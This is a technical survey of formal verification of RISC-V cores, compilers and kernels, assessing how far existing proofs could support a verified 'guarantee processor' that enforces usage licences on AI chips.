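Rival governments could each run the Ibex proof on their own computers, without relying on a tool vendor or on one another, which is a large advantage for chip governance. lowRISC runs the proof automatically as part of Ibex's development, so engineers soon find out if a change breaks it.

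lowRISC adds that any security property of RISC-V now holds for Ibex, apart from some minor caveats. One of them, the exact configuration, is not minor for anyone who wants to use OpenTitan. The Ibex documentation's *Ibex Configurations* lists the settings that OpenTitan uses, which differ from the ones in the 2025 proof.

| Feature | Ibex in the 2025 proof | Ibex in OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Three stages | Three stages |
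| Memory protection | PMP, verified | PMP with 16 regions |
| Bit-manipulation instructions | Off | On |
| Instruction cache | None | On, with error correction and scrambling |
| Multiplication and division | Results not proved | On, with a single-cycle multiplier |
| Debugging | Excluded | Hardware triggers on |
| Protection against physical attacks | Not among the features covered | On, including lockstep |

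The proof leaves out some of the features that a guarantee processor would need most. One is Ibex's form of lockstep, in which a second copy of the core runs a few cycles behind the first. According to *Security Features* in the Ibex documentation, the two copies share the register file and the cache memory, which have other defences. None of this hardware appears in the Sail specification, so someone would have to write a separate specification for it before proving it correct.

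OpenTitan relies on simulation for these features. Its engineers run random programs on the core and compare the results with a reference model's. According to the Ibex documentation, these tests cover more than 90 percent of the code and the planned functions, and the work is almost complete. This is strong testing by industry standards, but ordinary tests covered 97 percent of CHERIoT-Ibex's RTL by the time of its certification, and its designers still used two formal proofs.

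In March 2026, lowRISC's *Featured News* announced OpenTitan's first production use, in Chromebooks. The next version, Earl Grey 2, will add an optional CHERIoT mode, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC*. A switch that software can set only once will choose between CHERIoT and PMP.

The new mode could give a guarantee processor both CHERI and OpenTitan's defences against tampering. However, OpenTitan's *Ibex RISC-V Core Wrapper Technical Specification* lists the new version of the core at V0, the first stage of verification. The existing proofs of Ibex and CHERIoT-Ibex would help, but neither covers a core that can switch between the two modes.

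### COSMIC and a core that could run seL4

Neither Ibex nor CHERIoT-Ibex has the memory-management unit that seL4 needs. A UK project called COSMIC is working on a larger core that has one. According to lowRISC's *CHERI-Mocha Secure Enclave*, the project runs from November 2025 to March 2028 with government funding. lowRISC leads it, with support from Capabilities Limited, which specialises in CHERI. Oxford researchers are responsible for much of the formal verification.

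The project is designing CHERI-Mocha, a secure enclave, which is a protected subsystem inside a larger chip that stores secrets and makes security decisions. It will have two 64-bit CVA6-CHERI cores in lockstep and will reuse many parts of OpenTitan. lowRISC's *CHERI Mocha* explains that enclaves often run operating systems with virtual memory, such as those in the L4 family, to which seL4 belongs. *CVA6 CHERI Performance* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the core already runs Linux and CHERI-seL4 and follows the draft RISC-V standard for CHERI. On paper, this is the closest match to a guarantee processor among the cores with published verification work, although its designers intend it for other uses, such as storing passwords.

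CVA6-CHERI is much harder to verify than CHERIoT-Ibex because it can work on several instructions at once and keeps them in a list called a scoreboard until it commits their results. *COSMIC verification* (Ploix and van der Maas, 2026) explains why the obvious property, that every committed result matches the specification, fails for every k. The model checker can start with a wrong result in the scoreboard and leave it there indefinitely, as with the frozen registers.

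The CVA6-CHERI proof establishes that every result in the scoreboard is correct from the moment it appears. It compares each result with the output of a copy of the core's own calculating circuits, because comparing it with the full specification was too slow.

By 27 March 2026, the completed proofs showed that the core writes the correct values to its general registers for three groups of instructions: those that change capabilities in registers, basic arithmetic and logic, and jumps that do not cause exceptions. The proofs did not yet cover the control registers, the program counter, exceptions or memory operations, so they did not cover the store instruction that halts the AI chip.

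They had also found five bugs:

- The instruction for removing permissions could leave a combination that the standard does not allow.
- An instruction for setting bounds could produce wrong ones.
- The same instruction did not keep some of the address information up to date.
- The instruction for reading a capability's mode did not check that its permissions were valid.
- Capability instructions could run at the same time as jumps and other changes in control flow.

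Ploix and van der Maas do not say which of these an attacker could have exploited. Wrong bounds are clearly dangerous because they could let a parser access memory outside its buffer.

From May to August 2026, OX-FV, a temporary laboratory at Oxford, worked on the complete comparison of CVA6-CHERI with its Sail specification, multiplication and division for both CHERI cores, bit manipulation, and security proofs that do not depend on the instruction set. These would fill several of the gaps in the CHERIoT-Ibex proof, but the laboratory lists them as research areas and has not announced that any are complete. Ploix's proof code for CVA6-CHERI is not yet public, so outsiders cannot rerun it as they can the Ibex proof.

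CHERI-Mocha's hardware has developed faster than its formal verification. lowRISC released the first open version in March 2026 and acknowledged in *CHERI Mocha memory safe compute subsystem is now open* (2026) that formal verification still needed significant work. The second version, described in lowRISC's *A Linux-capable secure enclave chip design with CHERI*, starts Linux on reprogrammable hardware and adds a random number source, read-only memory for start-up code, and a circuit that checks firmware integrity. It also adds a debug module, which a chip maker would have to disable.

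The project has scheduled its first release candidate, with initial approval of the design and its verification, for December 2026. lowRISC is still looking for partners to manufacture the chip.

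## Processors and programs proved together

The proofs for Ibex and CVA6-CHERI end at an instruction-set specification, which is where compiler proofs begin. Different teams usually wrote the two sets of proofs, so anyone who wants to show that a particular program will halt a particular chip has to argue informally that the proofs fit together. A few research groups have replaced that argument with a single theorem about a program and the circuit that runs it.

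### Why one theorem is stronger than two

Suppose one team proves that the compiled licensing program meets its specification on an ISA model I₁, and another team proves that the RTL implements an ISA model I₂. If I₁ and I₂ differ, both theorems can be true and the chip can still break the licensing rule.

For example, RISC-V lets privileged software choose the order in which the core reads and writes the bytes of a number. The compiler team might leave this setting out of I₁ and assume the usual order, while the hardware team proves that the core obeys either setting. If the start-up code picks the wrong one, the program misbehaves even though both proofs are correct. Suppose the program keeps its count in a variable and reads the limit from a licence file. The count is still right, because the core reverses the bytes when it writes the variable and again when it reads it, but the limit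 is reversed only once, when it is read. The program would read the sample licence of 10^15 cycles as about 3.6 × 10^16 and let the chip run 36 times as long as permitted.

To join the two theorems, someone has to prove that I₁ and I₂ agree and that the machine starts in the state the compiler proof assumes. The attempt would expose the byte-order problem. If it succeeds, the result is:

RTL with the program in memory ⟹ the specification holds

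The ISA is now an intermediate result and no longer appears in the theorem's statement, so nobody has to trust it. Even an error in the ISA model would not harm this program. For example, if the model swapped the encodings of two instructions, a compiler and a core that both followed it would still work together.

*Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that when a processor and its programs are proved correct together, people have to trust only the top layer, the bottom layer and the proof checker. The paper traces such verified stacks back to the CLI project of the late 1980s, which had a verified processor and two verified compilers. One of the project's architects later called the languages they compiled too simple for practical use. The Verisoft project of the 2000s had a much more advanced processor that could run instructions out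 of order, but an unverified tool translated its design into Verilog, a common language for writing RTL.

### CakeML programs on the Silver processor

Lööw and colleagues designed a small 32-bit processor, Silver, and connected it to the verified CakeML compiler. Their main example is a program that counts the words in a text. In simplified form, the final theorem has two conditions and a conclusion:

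- The compiled program, the code for its system calls and an input of up to about 5 megabytes are in memory.
- Memory and the other components around the processor behave as modelled.
- Then, from some clock cycle onwards, the circuit has halted, and its output is the correct word count or the beginning of it.

If the program reports success, its output is complete. Otherwise the output may be partial, because CakeML's theorem allows a program to stop early if it runs out of memory. A short definition in logic specifies the correct count, and the circuit is written in Verilog.

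The team first proved that the CakeML program counts words correctly, then ran the compiler inside HOL4 to get machine code with a proof. The compiler's theorem assumed that an operating system carried out system calls, such as reading input. Silver has no operating system, so the team wrote these routines in machine code and verified them by hand.

The processor's proof then shows that for any number n of instructions, there is a number m of clock cycles after which the circuit reaches the same state as the ISA does after n instructions. The two numbers differ because the circuit sometimes has to wait for memory. Finally, a code generator turned the processor's HOL4 description into Verilog and produced a theorem that the two behave alike.

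Joining the layers exposed a serious mistake. The compiler's theorem made many assumptions about the machine, and those about pointer alignment contradicted one another. No machine could have satisfied them all, so the theorem was true but applied to no machine. The error was easy to fix, but it had reached the compiler's top-level theorem without anyone noticing. Programs also failed unexpectedly when the team first ran them on Silver, because the memory layout and start-up code were slightly wrong and the theorem had counted failed start-up checks as running out of memory.

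The table shows how the new theorem changed what people have to trust.

| CakeML on an Arm or x86 processor | CakeML on Silver |
|---|---|
| The operating system, including its loader | Proved system-call code, and whatever puts the program into memory |
| The model of the processor's instructions | Nothing, because the model is only a step in the proof |
| The processor's RTL and silicon | The model of Verilog, the tools that turn Verilog into a working circuit, and the chip |

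The Silver prototype ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reprogram. An Arm core on the same board used Linux and a Python script to load the memory and display the output. Some unverified Verilog connected Silver to the board. Lööw and colleagues say they chose this arrangement for convenience and could remove much of it.

Silver finishes each instruction before it starts the next, which makes it easy to verify but slow. It takes a few seconds to sort a file of 1,000 lines. Compiling a one-line program takes about four hours on Silver, compared with two or three seconds on a modern Intel processor. The researchers found the processor proof easy with the code generator's help, but preparing the system calls and memory took much more work than they expected.

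The processor theorem is also limited because it compares the circuit with the ISA only at the end of each instruction. In principle, a core could set an enable register to 1 in the middle of an instruction, set it back before the end, and still satisfy the theorem. The team had to prove separately that nothing changes in any clock cycle after the program has finished.

### The lightbulb and the garage door

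Silver's programs read input that is already in memory when they start, whereas a guarantee processor has to respond to devices as it runs. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) criticises earlier stacks for limited interaction, invented instruction sets and unrealistic input and output, and all three criticisms apply to Silver. The paper's own system is a controller that receives commands over Ethernet and switches a lightbulb on or off.

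The controller's software, including the application and device drivers, is written in Bedrock2, a small C-like language. A verified compiler translates the software to RISC-V machine code, which runs on a four-stage pipelined core written in Kami, a hardware language inside Rocq. The whole system is defined in Rocq as a single mathematical object, with one proof of functional correctness.

The theorem covers the device reads and writes that the core performs. In an allowed sequence, the controller starts up and then repeatedly checks for a packet. Each time, it finds none, rejects an invalid one, or receives a valid command and switches the lamp accordingly. The theorem requires only that the reads and writes so far form the beginning of an allowed sequence, so a core that froze between receiving a command and switching the lamp would not violate it. In a licensing program, this would be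 the same weakness as in the toy specification that let the chip run forever, and the remedy would again be an interlock that requires regular permission.

Separate subteams designed the software and the processor, each with its own specification of RISC-V, and part of the project was proving that the two specifications match.

*The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller first built from a commercial RISC-V microcontroller and C code compiled with GCC. The researchers then replaced the hardware and the software separately, and found that the verified hardware ran the GCC-compiled code and the verified software ran on the commercial microcontroller. This is good evidence that the model of RISC-V is realistic, even though the final theorem does not depend on it.

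Below the Kami description, people have to trust the translation into Verilog (which goes through another hardware language, Bluespec), the later design tools and the chip. They also have to trust the model of the Ethernet card. According to the developers of *heRVé*, a newer core, nobody actively maintains Kami any more.

The lightbulb system was followed by a server that could open and close a garage door. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) verified all of the server's software, which flips one bit of state when it receives an authenticated network message. The specification is written in terms of machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic-curve cryptography, not a programming language, so an auditor would not need to understand Bedrock2 or trust any compiler.

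This software is the closest in this group to the licensing program, because a licence is an authenticated message and the enable register holds one bit. Its memory use also has fixed limits, which avoids CakeML's problem of running out of memory at a bad moment. However, the theorem extends only down to machine language, so it assumes the processor is correct. The lightbulb project shows how to connect such software to a core, but the 2024 theorem does not include that connection.

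Erbsen and colleagues proved some libraries as mathematical functions and others as C-like programs or machine code, and combined the proofs into one result that Rocq's small proof checker verifies. Their productivity varied widely between methods, and they recommend only some of them for future projects. Like their system, a guarantee processor would need a mixture of cryptography, parsing and device control.

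### Timing and the wires of a security module

None of these theorems covers timing, so a signing key could still leak through the time a signature takes. Two frameworks from MIT, Knox and Parfait, address this for hardware security modules (HSMs), devices that store secret keys and perform a few operations with them. In *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (2022), Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Knox to verify the complete hardware and software of three HSMs, including timing.

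Their definition of security compares the real circuit with an imaginary device. The imaginary device contains the specification and an emulator that must imitate every signal on the real circuit's wires. The emulator can send commands to the specification and receive the answers, but it has no access to stored secrets. The theorem is that nobody who sets the input wires and reads the output wires in every clock cycle can tell the two devices apart:

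real circuit ≈ specification + emulator

Suppose the real circuit takes 1,000 cycles to sign a message when one bit of the key is 0, and 1,200 when it is 1. The emulator has no access to that bit, so no emulator can always reply at the right time, and the proof fails. If a working emulator exists, everything visible on the wires, including timing, depends only on information that the specification allows the user to see.

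Knox compared the specification directly with the circuit, and its automatic solvers could not handle public-key cryptography. Parfait, its 2024 successor, divides the comparison into steps across five levels. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues proved in Rocq that the relation used to compare levels, ≈, is transitive, so if A ≈ B and B ≈ C, then A ≈ C.

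| Level | One step | Link to the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A whole command, such as "sign this message" | |
| Program in Low\*, a language designed for proofs | A whole command, as bytes | The developer's proof |
| C code | A whole command, as bytes | The KaRaMeL compiler, partly verified on paper |
| Assembly code | A whole command, as bytes | CompCert |
| Complete circuit with its firmware | One clock cycle | Automatic comparison of the two levels |

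For the last link, a tool runs the assembly code and the circuit side by side, using symbols instead of particular values. The symbolic expressions would soon become too complicated for a solver, so the tool pauses after many of the instructions and checks that the registers or memory match. It then replaces each pair of matching expressions with one new symbol and continues. Verifying one signature this way takes tens of millions of clock cycles and hundreds of millions of solver queries.

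The circuit contains the final firmware, so this comparison also covers the output of the assembler and linker, which CompCert's theorem does not cover. It also catches stack overflows, because the assembly model has an unlimited stack and the circuit does not. GCC compiles parts of the system software, but people don't have to trust GCC, because the tool checks the resulting machine code.

Athalye and colleagues verified two programs, each on two RISC-V cores. One program signs certificates, and the other protects stored passwords.

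| | Certificate signer | Password hasher |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 40 lines | 30 lines |
| Software | 2,300 lines | 1,000 lines |
| Hardware, with the Ibex core | 13,500 lines | 13,500 lines |
| Software proof | 500 lines | 200 lines, written in two hours with the program |
| Time to check the hardware with Ibex | 80 hours | 6 minutes |
| Time to check the hardware with PicoRV32 | 100 hours | About 8 minutes |

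The hardware proof for Ibex took about 310 lines, and adapting it to PicoRV32, a smaller core, took two hours and 10 new lines. These figures exclude the time spent building the framework, and the software proofs reuse a large verified cryptography library. Still, they suggest that a second or third application can take little work.

Parfait requires little effort partly because it proves only that the core runs this particular firmware correctly, not that the core implements RISC-V. A bug in an instruction that the firmware never uses would not affect the result. But even a small change to the firmware requires a new check of the hardware, while the proof about Silver applies to any program.

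Parfait covers more of the circuit's behaviour than Silver or the lightbulb, but the connections between its layers are weaker because it has no single machine-checked theorem like theirs. Its proofs come from several tools, and written arguments connect them. For instance, KaRaMeL and CompCert each have a definition of C, and the researchers assume that both give the same result for the HSM's code. A mismatch there would be the kind of error that Lööw and colleagues found by joining their layers in one prover.

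People also have to trust the automatic solver, the tool that turns the Verilog into a model for the proof, and everything below the RTL. The threat model excludes attacks that use power consumption, temperature or electromagnetic radiation, and the owner of an AI chip could try all of these. The researchers used a two-stage version of the Ibex core, changed how it resets and replaced its multiplier, so it differs from the core in OpenTitan.

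The certificate signer is fast enough for occasional use. At 100 megahertz, it makes 1.1 signatures a second, compared with 8.1 for the same code compiled with GCC and 12 to 14 for two commercial HSMs. At that speed, a guarantee processor could easily sign one report an hour, but it would need about two and a half hours to sign a separate message for each of 10,000 partner chips before a job.

The signer derives its random-looking numbers from a secret key and a counter. A guarantee processor that generates session keys would probably use a hardware source of random numbers instead, which makes it harder to define what counts as a leak. In an MIT thesis, Zhao (2024) extended the definition to such devices and built a tool, Karatroc, for verifying them.

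### Work on newer cores and kernels

Another way to avoid relying on the compiler and the ISA in the proof is to check machine code directly on a core that already has a proof. Rosemeyer did this for two routines of CHERIoT's operating system on the RTL of CHERIoT-Ibex. Each routine is described as a sequence of instructions passing through the last stage of the pipeline. A model checker then searches everything the core could do during that sequence for a run that leaves a forbidden capability in a register.

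The proof for the unsealing routine is complete, apart from the bug it exposed. The results for the switcher, which changes between threads, are partial and rely on simplifications. The time needed grew roughly in proportion to the length of the code, so the method could probably handle somewhat longer routines. Rosemeyer believes this is the first proof about binary code executing directly on verified hardware. Silver's programs also ran on a verified processor, but their proofs used an ISA as an intermediate step.

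These proofs show that the code does not leak certain capabilities, not that it computes the right result. Still, the core of the toy licensing program is only a few instructions long, so it is a reasonable candidate for this approach. A model checker might be able to prove that the program always stores 0 to the enable register after a usage reading at the limit.

Vijayaraghavan, at Google, is trying to build a complete stack for CHERIoT in Guru, a language inside Rocq for specifying, proving and generating hardware. Each step in Guru represents one clock cycle of the whole system, so a proof about the pipeline can include its timing. In 2025 the ISA specification was available, but the processor, with at least three pipeline stages, was unfinished.

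The operating system also has a specification, which requires each switch between threads, and each call between compartments, to behave as if it happened in a single step. CHERIoT's current system turns off interrupts to achieve this, but Vijayaraghavan notes that it sometimes does so unnecessarily and sometimes fails to when it should. The plan is to fix these problems and then prove the system correct. The result would be closer to a usable guarantee processor than Silver or the lightbulb, because it would isolate a faulty message parser from the rule checker.

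heRVé, a 32-bit RISC-V core, already has some of the features that an operating system needs. Its developers wrote it in Kôika, another hardware language inside Rocq, whose compiler to Verilog has a proof. They added interrupts, two privilege levels and PMP, the form of memory protection that plain Ibex uses. Start-up code can lock a PMP setting so that even the most privileged software cannot change it until the next reset. On a guarantee processor, such a lock could keep the network code away from the enable register.

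However, the proofs cover only the shadow stack, a protected copy of return addresses that stops an attacker from redirecting a program. The developers tested memory protection with small programs and list proving it as future work, along with proving that the core implements RISC-V. The core has run two simple example programs on Zephyr, a small operating system, but it has no multiplication instruction and cannot yet receive interrupts from external devices.

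heRVé's developers also changed how they prove things. Writing proofs by hand in Rocq was tedious, and changes to the processor often broke them. An automatic solver now does the work, taking between 2 and 205 seconds per property, and the old proofs continued to hold as the core grew. In exchange, people have to trust the solver, because Rocq does not check its answers.

Other researchers are extending software proofs down to the hardware. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof, written with AI agents, about xv6, a small teaching operating system. The proof uses the official Sail model of RISC-V and includes models of a serial port, an interrupt controller and a disk. The proofs about the kernel's functions take up 446,000 lines, and another 26,000 cover start-up, the assembly of the whole system and the top-level theorem. seL4's proofs assume,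 among other things, that start-up code and devices are correct.

The theorem about xv6 relies on the Sail model to describe the processor, and the Ibex proof uses the same model as its specification. Ibex cannot run xv6 because it lacks virtual memory, but a larger core proved against that model could in principle extend the verification of xv6 down to the hardware. The two proofs would still be in different tools. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) proposes a definition of the instruction set meant to connect compiler proofs with hardware proofs.

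### A counter, a register and an update

The licensing program has to read a counter, control a register and accept updates. No system described here does all three with a proof that extends down to the RTL.

| System | Reading usage | Controlling the chip | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | Can read only input loaded before the start | Can only output text | None |
| Lightbulb | Reads a real device, the Ethernet card | Switches one output on or off | None |
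| Garage-door server | Reads authenticated packets | Flips one bit, but with no processor proof | None |
| Parfait | Can keep a count in permanent memory | Can only reply to commands | None, because the firmware is in read-only memory |
| CHERIoT in Guru | Unfinished | Unfinished | Planned |
| heRVé | Has a cycle counter, without a proof | Can write to devices, without a proof | None |

The lightbulb controller would be easiest to adapt for the first two tasks. Its software already reads device registers, makes a decision and writes a single bit. The developers would have to add a model of the usage counter and replace the lamp specification with the licensing rule.

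Parfait's HSMs wait for commands, so an owner could prevent a check by never sending one. This stops being a problem if the AI chip needs permission to run. The interlock could request permission for n more operations, and the whole specification of the rule could look like this:

```
Request n:
  if n <= limit - used then
    used := used + n
    reply Granted
  else
    reply Refused
```

The design also handles power cuts. An HSM built with Parfait writes its new state to permanent memory before it replies, and it keeps two copies so that an interrupted write cannot damage the current one. If the owner cut the power before the new count was saved, the chip would not get permission. Cutting it afterwards would only waste operations that the owner had paid for.

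A separate circuit, which can be very small, would have to count the n operations and then stop the chip. Lööw and colleagues demonstrated their Verilog generator on a circuit that counts pulses and sets a flag once the count exceeds ten. They proved that the flag is eventually set if pulses keep arriving, and the generator carried the result over to the Verilog. With a larger counter and a flag that stops the chip, this circuit would be most of what the interlock needs.

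Updates are harder, because each finished theorem covers a fixed program. New data, such as a licence with a higher limit, could arrive as an authenticated command without changing the program. A new rule that needs new code changes the program, so the old theorem no longer applies.

With Silver or the lightbulb, a team could keep the proofs of the compiler and processor and prove only the new rule. With Parfait, it would also have to check the hardware again, which took 80 to 100 hours for the certificate signer. A check that long would allow an update every three months, but not every ten minutes as Davidad suggested.

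The code that installs updates needs its own proof, since an attacker who could replace the program would not need to find a bug in it. In 2025, Vijayaraghavan was still planning a verified updater for CHERIoT, which would accept only authenticated changes to applications and the operating system, and a verified loader, which would decrypt each program with a key the rest of the platform cannot read.

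## What the proofs cover when combined on an AI chip

No project has verified a complete guarantee processor, so a team that wanted one would have to combine proofs from several projects. The table shows how far each system has been verified at each layer. "Proved" means a finished proof covers the layer, apart from the exclusions in earlier sections. "Partly" means the proof is unfinished, establishes a narrower property or covers only part of the layer. "Trusted" means people rely on testing, review or the maker's assurances. A dash means the system has no such layer.

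| System | Program logic | Kernel | Binary | ISA | RTL | Netlist | Timing | Silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 32-bit Arm | Trusted | Proved | Proved | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| seL4, 64-bit RISC-V | Trusted | Proved | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| NVIDIA's SPARK firmware | Partly | Partly | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
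| ACE | Trusted | Partly | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Program compiled with CompCert or Pancake | Trusted | — | Partly | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Program compiled with CakeML | Trusted | — | Proved | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Morello | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Proved | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
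| Ibex | Trusted | — | Trusted | Trusted | Proved | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| CHERIoT-Ibex | Trusted | Partly | Partly | Partly | Proved | Trusted | Partly | Trusted |
| CVA6-CHERI | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Partly | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Silver | Proved | — | Proved | Proved | Proved | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Lightbulb | Proved | — | Proved | Proved | Partly | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
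| Garage-door server | Proved | — | Proved | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Parfait | Proved | — | Partly | Proved | Proved | Trusted | Proved | Trusted |

The Morello proof is about the ISA itself. In the Silver, lightbulb and Parfait proofs, the ISA is only a step between the program and the circuit, so nobody has to trust a model of it.

Two proofs fit together only if one establishes what the other assumes, and proofs from different rows seldom do. If they did, combining the best entry in each column would leave only the netlist and the silicon to trust. The mismatches become clear when one tries to build a guarantee processor from these parts, either as a full system with a kernel or as a single program on a small core.

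### seL4 on CVA6-CHERI

The larger design runs seL4 on CVA6-CHERI, the 64-bit core in lowRISC's CHERI-Mocha enclave. It has the same four programs as the earlier seL4 example. The rule checker's store of 0 depends on these steps:

| Step | Existing proof | What people would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The rule checker decides to store 0 | None | The whole program, until someone proves it against the rule |
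| A compiler translates the rule checker | CompCert's theorem | The preprocessor, assembler and linker |
| seL4 keeps other programs away from the register | Functional correctness and integrity, for the HiFive board | Start-up code, assembly code and any change made for this core |
| A compiler translates seL4 | A check of the RISC-V binary from 2021 | GCC, until someone updates the check |
| The processor translates the register's address | None | The memory-management unit |
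| The core carries out the store | Results of arithmetic, jumps and capability instructions | Memory operations, exceptions and control registers |

The rule checker would also contain a short Microkit library that waits for events and calls the right function. Weibel and colleagues verified the library's code with fully automatic tools. The kernel proof has an extra gap on RISC-V, where the seL4 Foundation says verification of the fast path, a shortcut through the kernel for the most common messages, is still in progress. A designer who wanted the proof to cover every message would have to do without the shortcut.

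This design relies on four descriptions of RISC-V. CompCert uses one in Rocq, seL4's kernel proof uses a hardware model in Isabelle/HOL, and seL4's binary check uses a model in HOL4. The CVA6-CHERI proof uses a Sail specification that a compiler turns into a circuit. Someone would have to prove that all four agree on every instruction the software uses. Even then, no single tool could check the whole argument, so people would have to accept in one prover a theorem checked in another.

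Interrupts cause a less obvious mismatch. CompCert's theorem assumes that the rule checker runs alone, but on seL4 a timer interrupt can stop the program between reading the usage counter and storing the 0. The theorem still applies if the kernel later restores every register and leaves the program's memory unchanged. seL4's proofs cover most of this, but the kernel proof assumes that the hand-written assembly code for saving and restoring registers is correct. The context-switch bug that the Foundation fixed in July 2026 violated this assumption on Arm.

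The largest gap is address translation. The name `run_enable` in the program stands for a virtual address, and a 64-bit RISC-V core typically finds the physical address like this:

1. It uses 9 bits of the virtual address to pick an entry in a top-level page table, which gives the location of a second table.
2. It uses the next 9 bits to pick an entry in the second table, which gives the location of a third.
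3. It uses 9 more bits to pick an entry in the third table, which holds the number of a physical page and the permissions for it.
4. It checks the permissions, adds the last 12 bits as a position within the page, and saves the translation for next time.

seL4's proof establishes that the entries in memory are right, so that only the rule checker has a writable entry for the register's page. It assumes that the processor reads them correctly and never uses an old translation that the kernel has withdrawn. The CVA6-CHERI proof could one day justify that assumption, but it has not reached memory operations yet.

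This part has little precedent. Ploix and van der Maas build on ISA-Formal, a method that Arm's engineers had applied to eight processors by 2016, finding bugs in all of them. Ploix and colleagues point out that those proofs held only up to a fixed depth and left out exceptions and the memory-management unit. Ibex and CHERIoT-Ibex avoid the problem of verifying a memory-management unit because they have no address translation, but this also means seL4 cannot run on them.

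The CVA6-CHERI proof shows that each instruction it covers will produce the correct result if the registers and the instruction are correct at the start. Ploix and van der Maas note that this does not establish that the program counter was right, so the core could execute the wrong instruction correctly.

CHERI-Mocha's two cores will run in lockstep. A proof about one core carries over to the pair if both cores start with the same value in every register and receive the same inputs, and if the circuit that compares them can only raise an alarm. Registers that a reset does not clear often make it hard to start both cores with the same values, because their contents at power-up are unpredictable. If a designer ran the two cores separately to gain speed, seL4's proof would no longer apply, because it covers only one core.

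The proofs do not cover timing in this design, because the proof of seL4's time protection is unfinished and there is no published proof that CVA6-CHERI provides the hardware support that time protection needs.

### Turning on CHERI

seL4 already runs on CVA6-CHERI. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI-seL4 and CHERI-Microkit released* announced a prototype in July 2025 that works on reprogrammable hardware and in an emulator. The project is independent of the seL4 Foundation. Its developers have proposed their changes to the main version of seL4, which does not include them yet, according to the University of Cambridge.

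Slides on the seL4 Foundation's website compare two ways to build seL4 with CHERI. In the first, programs use CHERI pointers but the kernel mostly remains ordinary code, with a new message for CHERI faults and a way to mark which pages can use capabilities. If the designer turns CHERI off, the kernel is the same as before. In the second, the kernel itself uses CHERI pointers. This makes most kernel objects larger and changes how seL4 stores its own capabilities, which, according to the slides, "Breaks verification".

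The lighter version is the better starting point, but the existing proof does not cover it once CHERI is enabled. For example, the kernel then has to save and restore registers that hold whole capabilities with their tags. If it set the tag on a value that was not a capability when saved, it would forge a pointer.

The prototype also lacks some of the protections that CHERI hardware offers. According to the University of Cambridge, programs running directly on the kernel get bounds checks, but not yet compartments or protection against using memory they have already freed. The rule checker therefore could not yet confine its own parser with a few capabilities, as in the earlier CHERI example. The parser would have to be a separate seL4 program, and CHERI would catch only overflows inside it.

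CHERI programs also need a compiler that generates CHERI instructions, and none of the verified compilers does, so the rule checker cannot have both CHERI's protection and CompCert's theorem. Since CHERI-Microkit can run ordinary C programs beside CHERI ones, a sensible compromise would be to compile the rule checker with CompCert and use CHERI for the network stack and the parser, which handle data from attackers.

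### One program on an Ibex core

The smaller design has no kernel. One program on an Ibex core grants or refuses the interlock's requests for more operations, as in the earlier Parfait example. A separate processor handles the network and passes complete licences to the Ibex core through a mailbox, but cannot access that core's memory. The program checks each licence's signature before raising the limit.

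With Parfait's method, a team could prove the program together with the circuit, including the timing of its replies. There would be no page tables and no context switches, and nobody would have to reconcile four models of RISC-V. People would still have to trust:

- Parfait's tools and the written arguments that connect its levels
- the permanent memory, which must keep the usage count when the power fails
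- the lockstep and anti-tampering features that a real chip would add to the verified version of Ibex.

This list is much shorter, but the processor can also do much less. For example, it could not merge usage logs from a million chips or install a new kind of rule. Checking a signature uses roughly the same kind of computation as making one, so each change to the code might need a new proof check that takes about as long as the one for Parfait's certificate signer.

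Running the lightbulb's verified software on the separately verified Ibex core would not avoid the repeated check. The software might well run, since both use 32-bit RISC-V, but the lightbulb's compiler proof uses a RISC-V specification written for Rocq, while the Ibex proof uses the Sail one, and nobody has proved that they agree. Silver cannot replace Ibex here, because it has its own instruction set and the lightbulb's compiler generates only RISC-V code.

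CHERIoT-Ibex, the CHERI core with the most complete proof, would be an even worse match. Its proof covers a configuration that has 16 registers instead of the usual 32 and runs in pure capability mode, where every load and store needs a capability. Ordinary RISC-V code would fail at its first memory access. The core therefore cannot run the output of any of the verified compilers.

### Between the core and the AI chip

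In both designs, the processor proof ends where a request leaves the core with the enable register's address and a value of 0. The proof also takes inputs from outside the core as given. Ploix and colleagues ensure that the core and the specification read the same data from memory, but not that the data is correct.

The proof of Ibex's fetch unit shows that an instruction keeps the right address as it passes through the unit, but not that the start-up memory supplied the right instruction. lowRISC's second version of CHERI-Mocha has a connection to outside storage. If its start-up program checked firmware in that storage and then read it again to run it, an owner who controlled the storage could supply a good copy for the check and a different one afterwards. The start-up program therefore has to copy the firmware into internal memory first, then check and run that copy.

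Ordinary memory could also defeat the rule. If the program stores a new usage total and the memory controller later returns the old one, a correct core will still compare the old total with the limit. Ploix and colleagues wanted to state that memory returns tagged capabilities only if the core stored them there. That would have required a model of memory, which they considered difficult in practice, so they constrained the format of the capabilities instead.

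The usage counter has a further complication on a 32-bit core. The sample licence of 10^15 cycles needs a 50-bit counter, so the program has to read it in two halves. Suppose the counter stands at 4,294,967,295, the largest number that fits in the lower half:

1. The program reads the upper half and gets 0.
2. The counter advances by one, so the upper half becomes 1 and the lower half becomes 0.
3. The program reads the lower half and gets 0.

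The program concludes that the chip has used no cycles. The next reading would correct this, but a program that deducted the difference between readings from the licence could get a negative number. The usual solution is to read the counter's upper half again and start over if it has changed. A software proof would not reveal the problem if its model kept the counter constant during the two reads.

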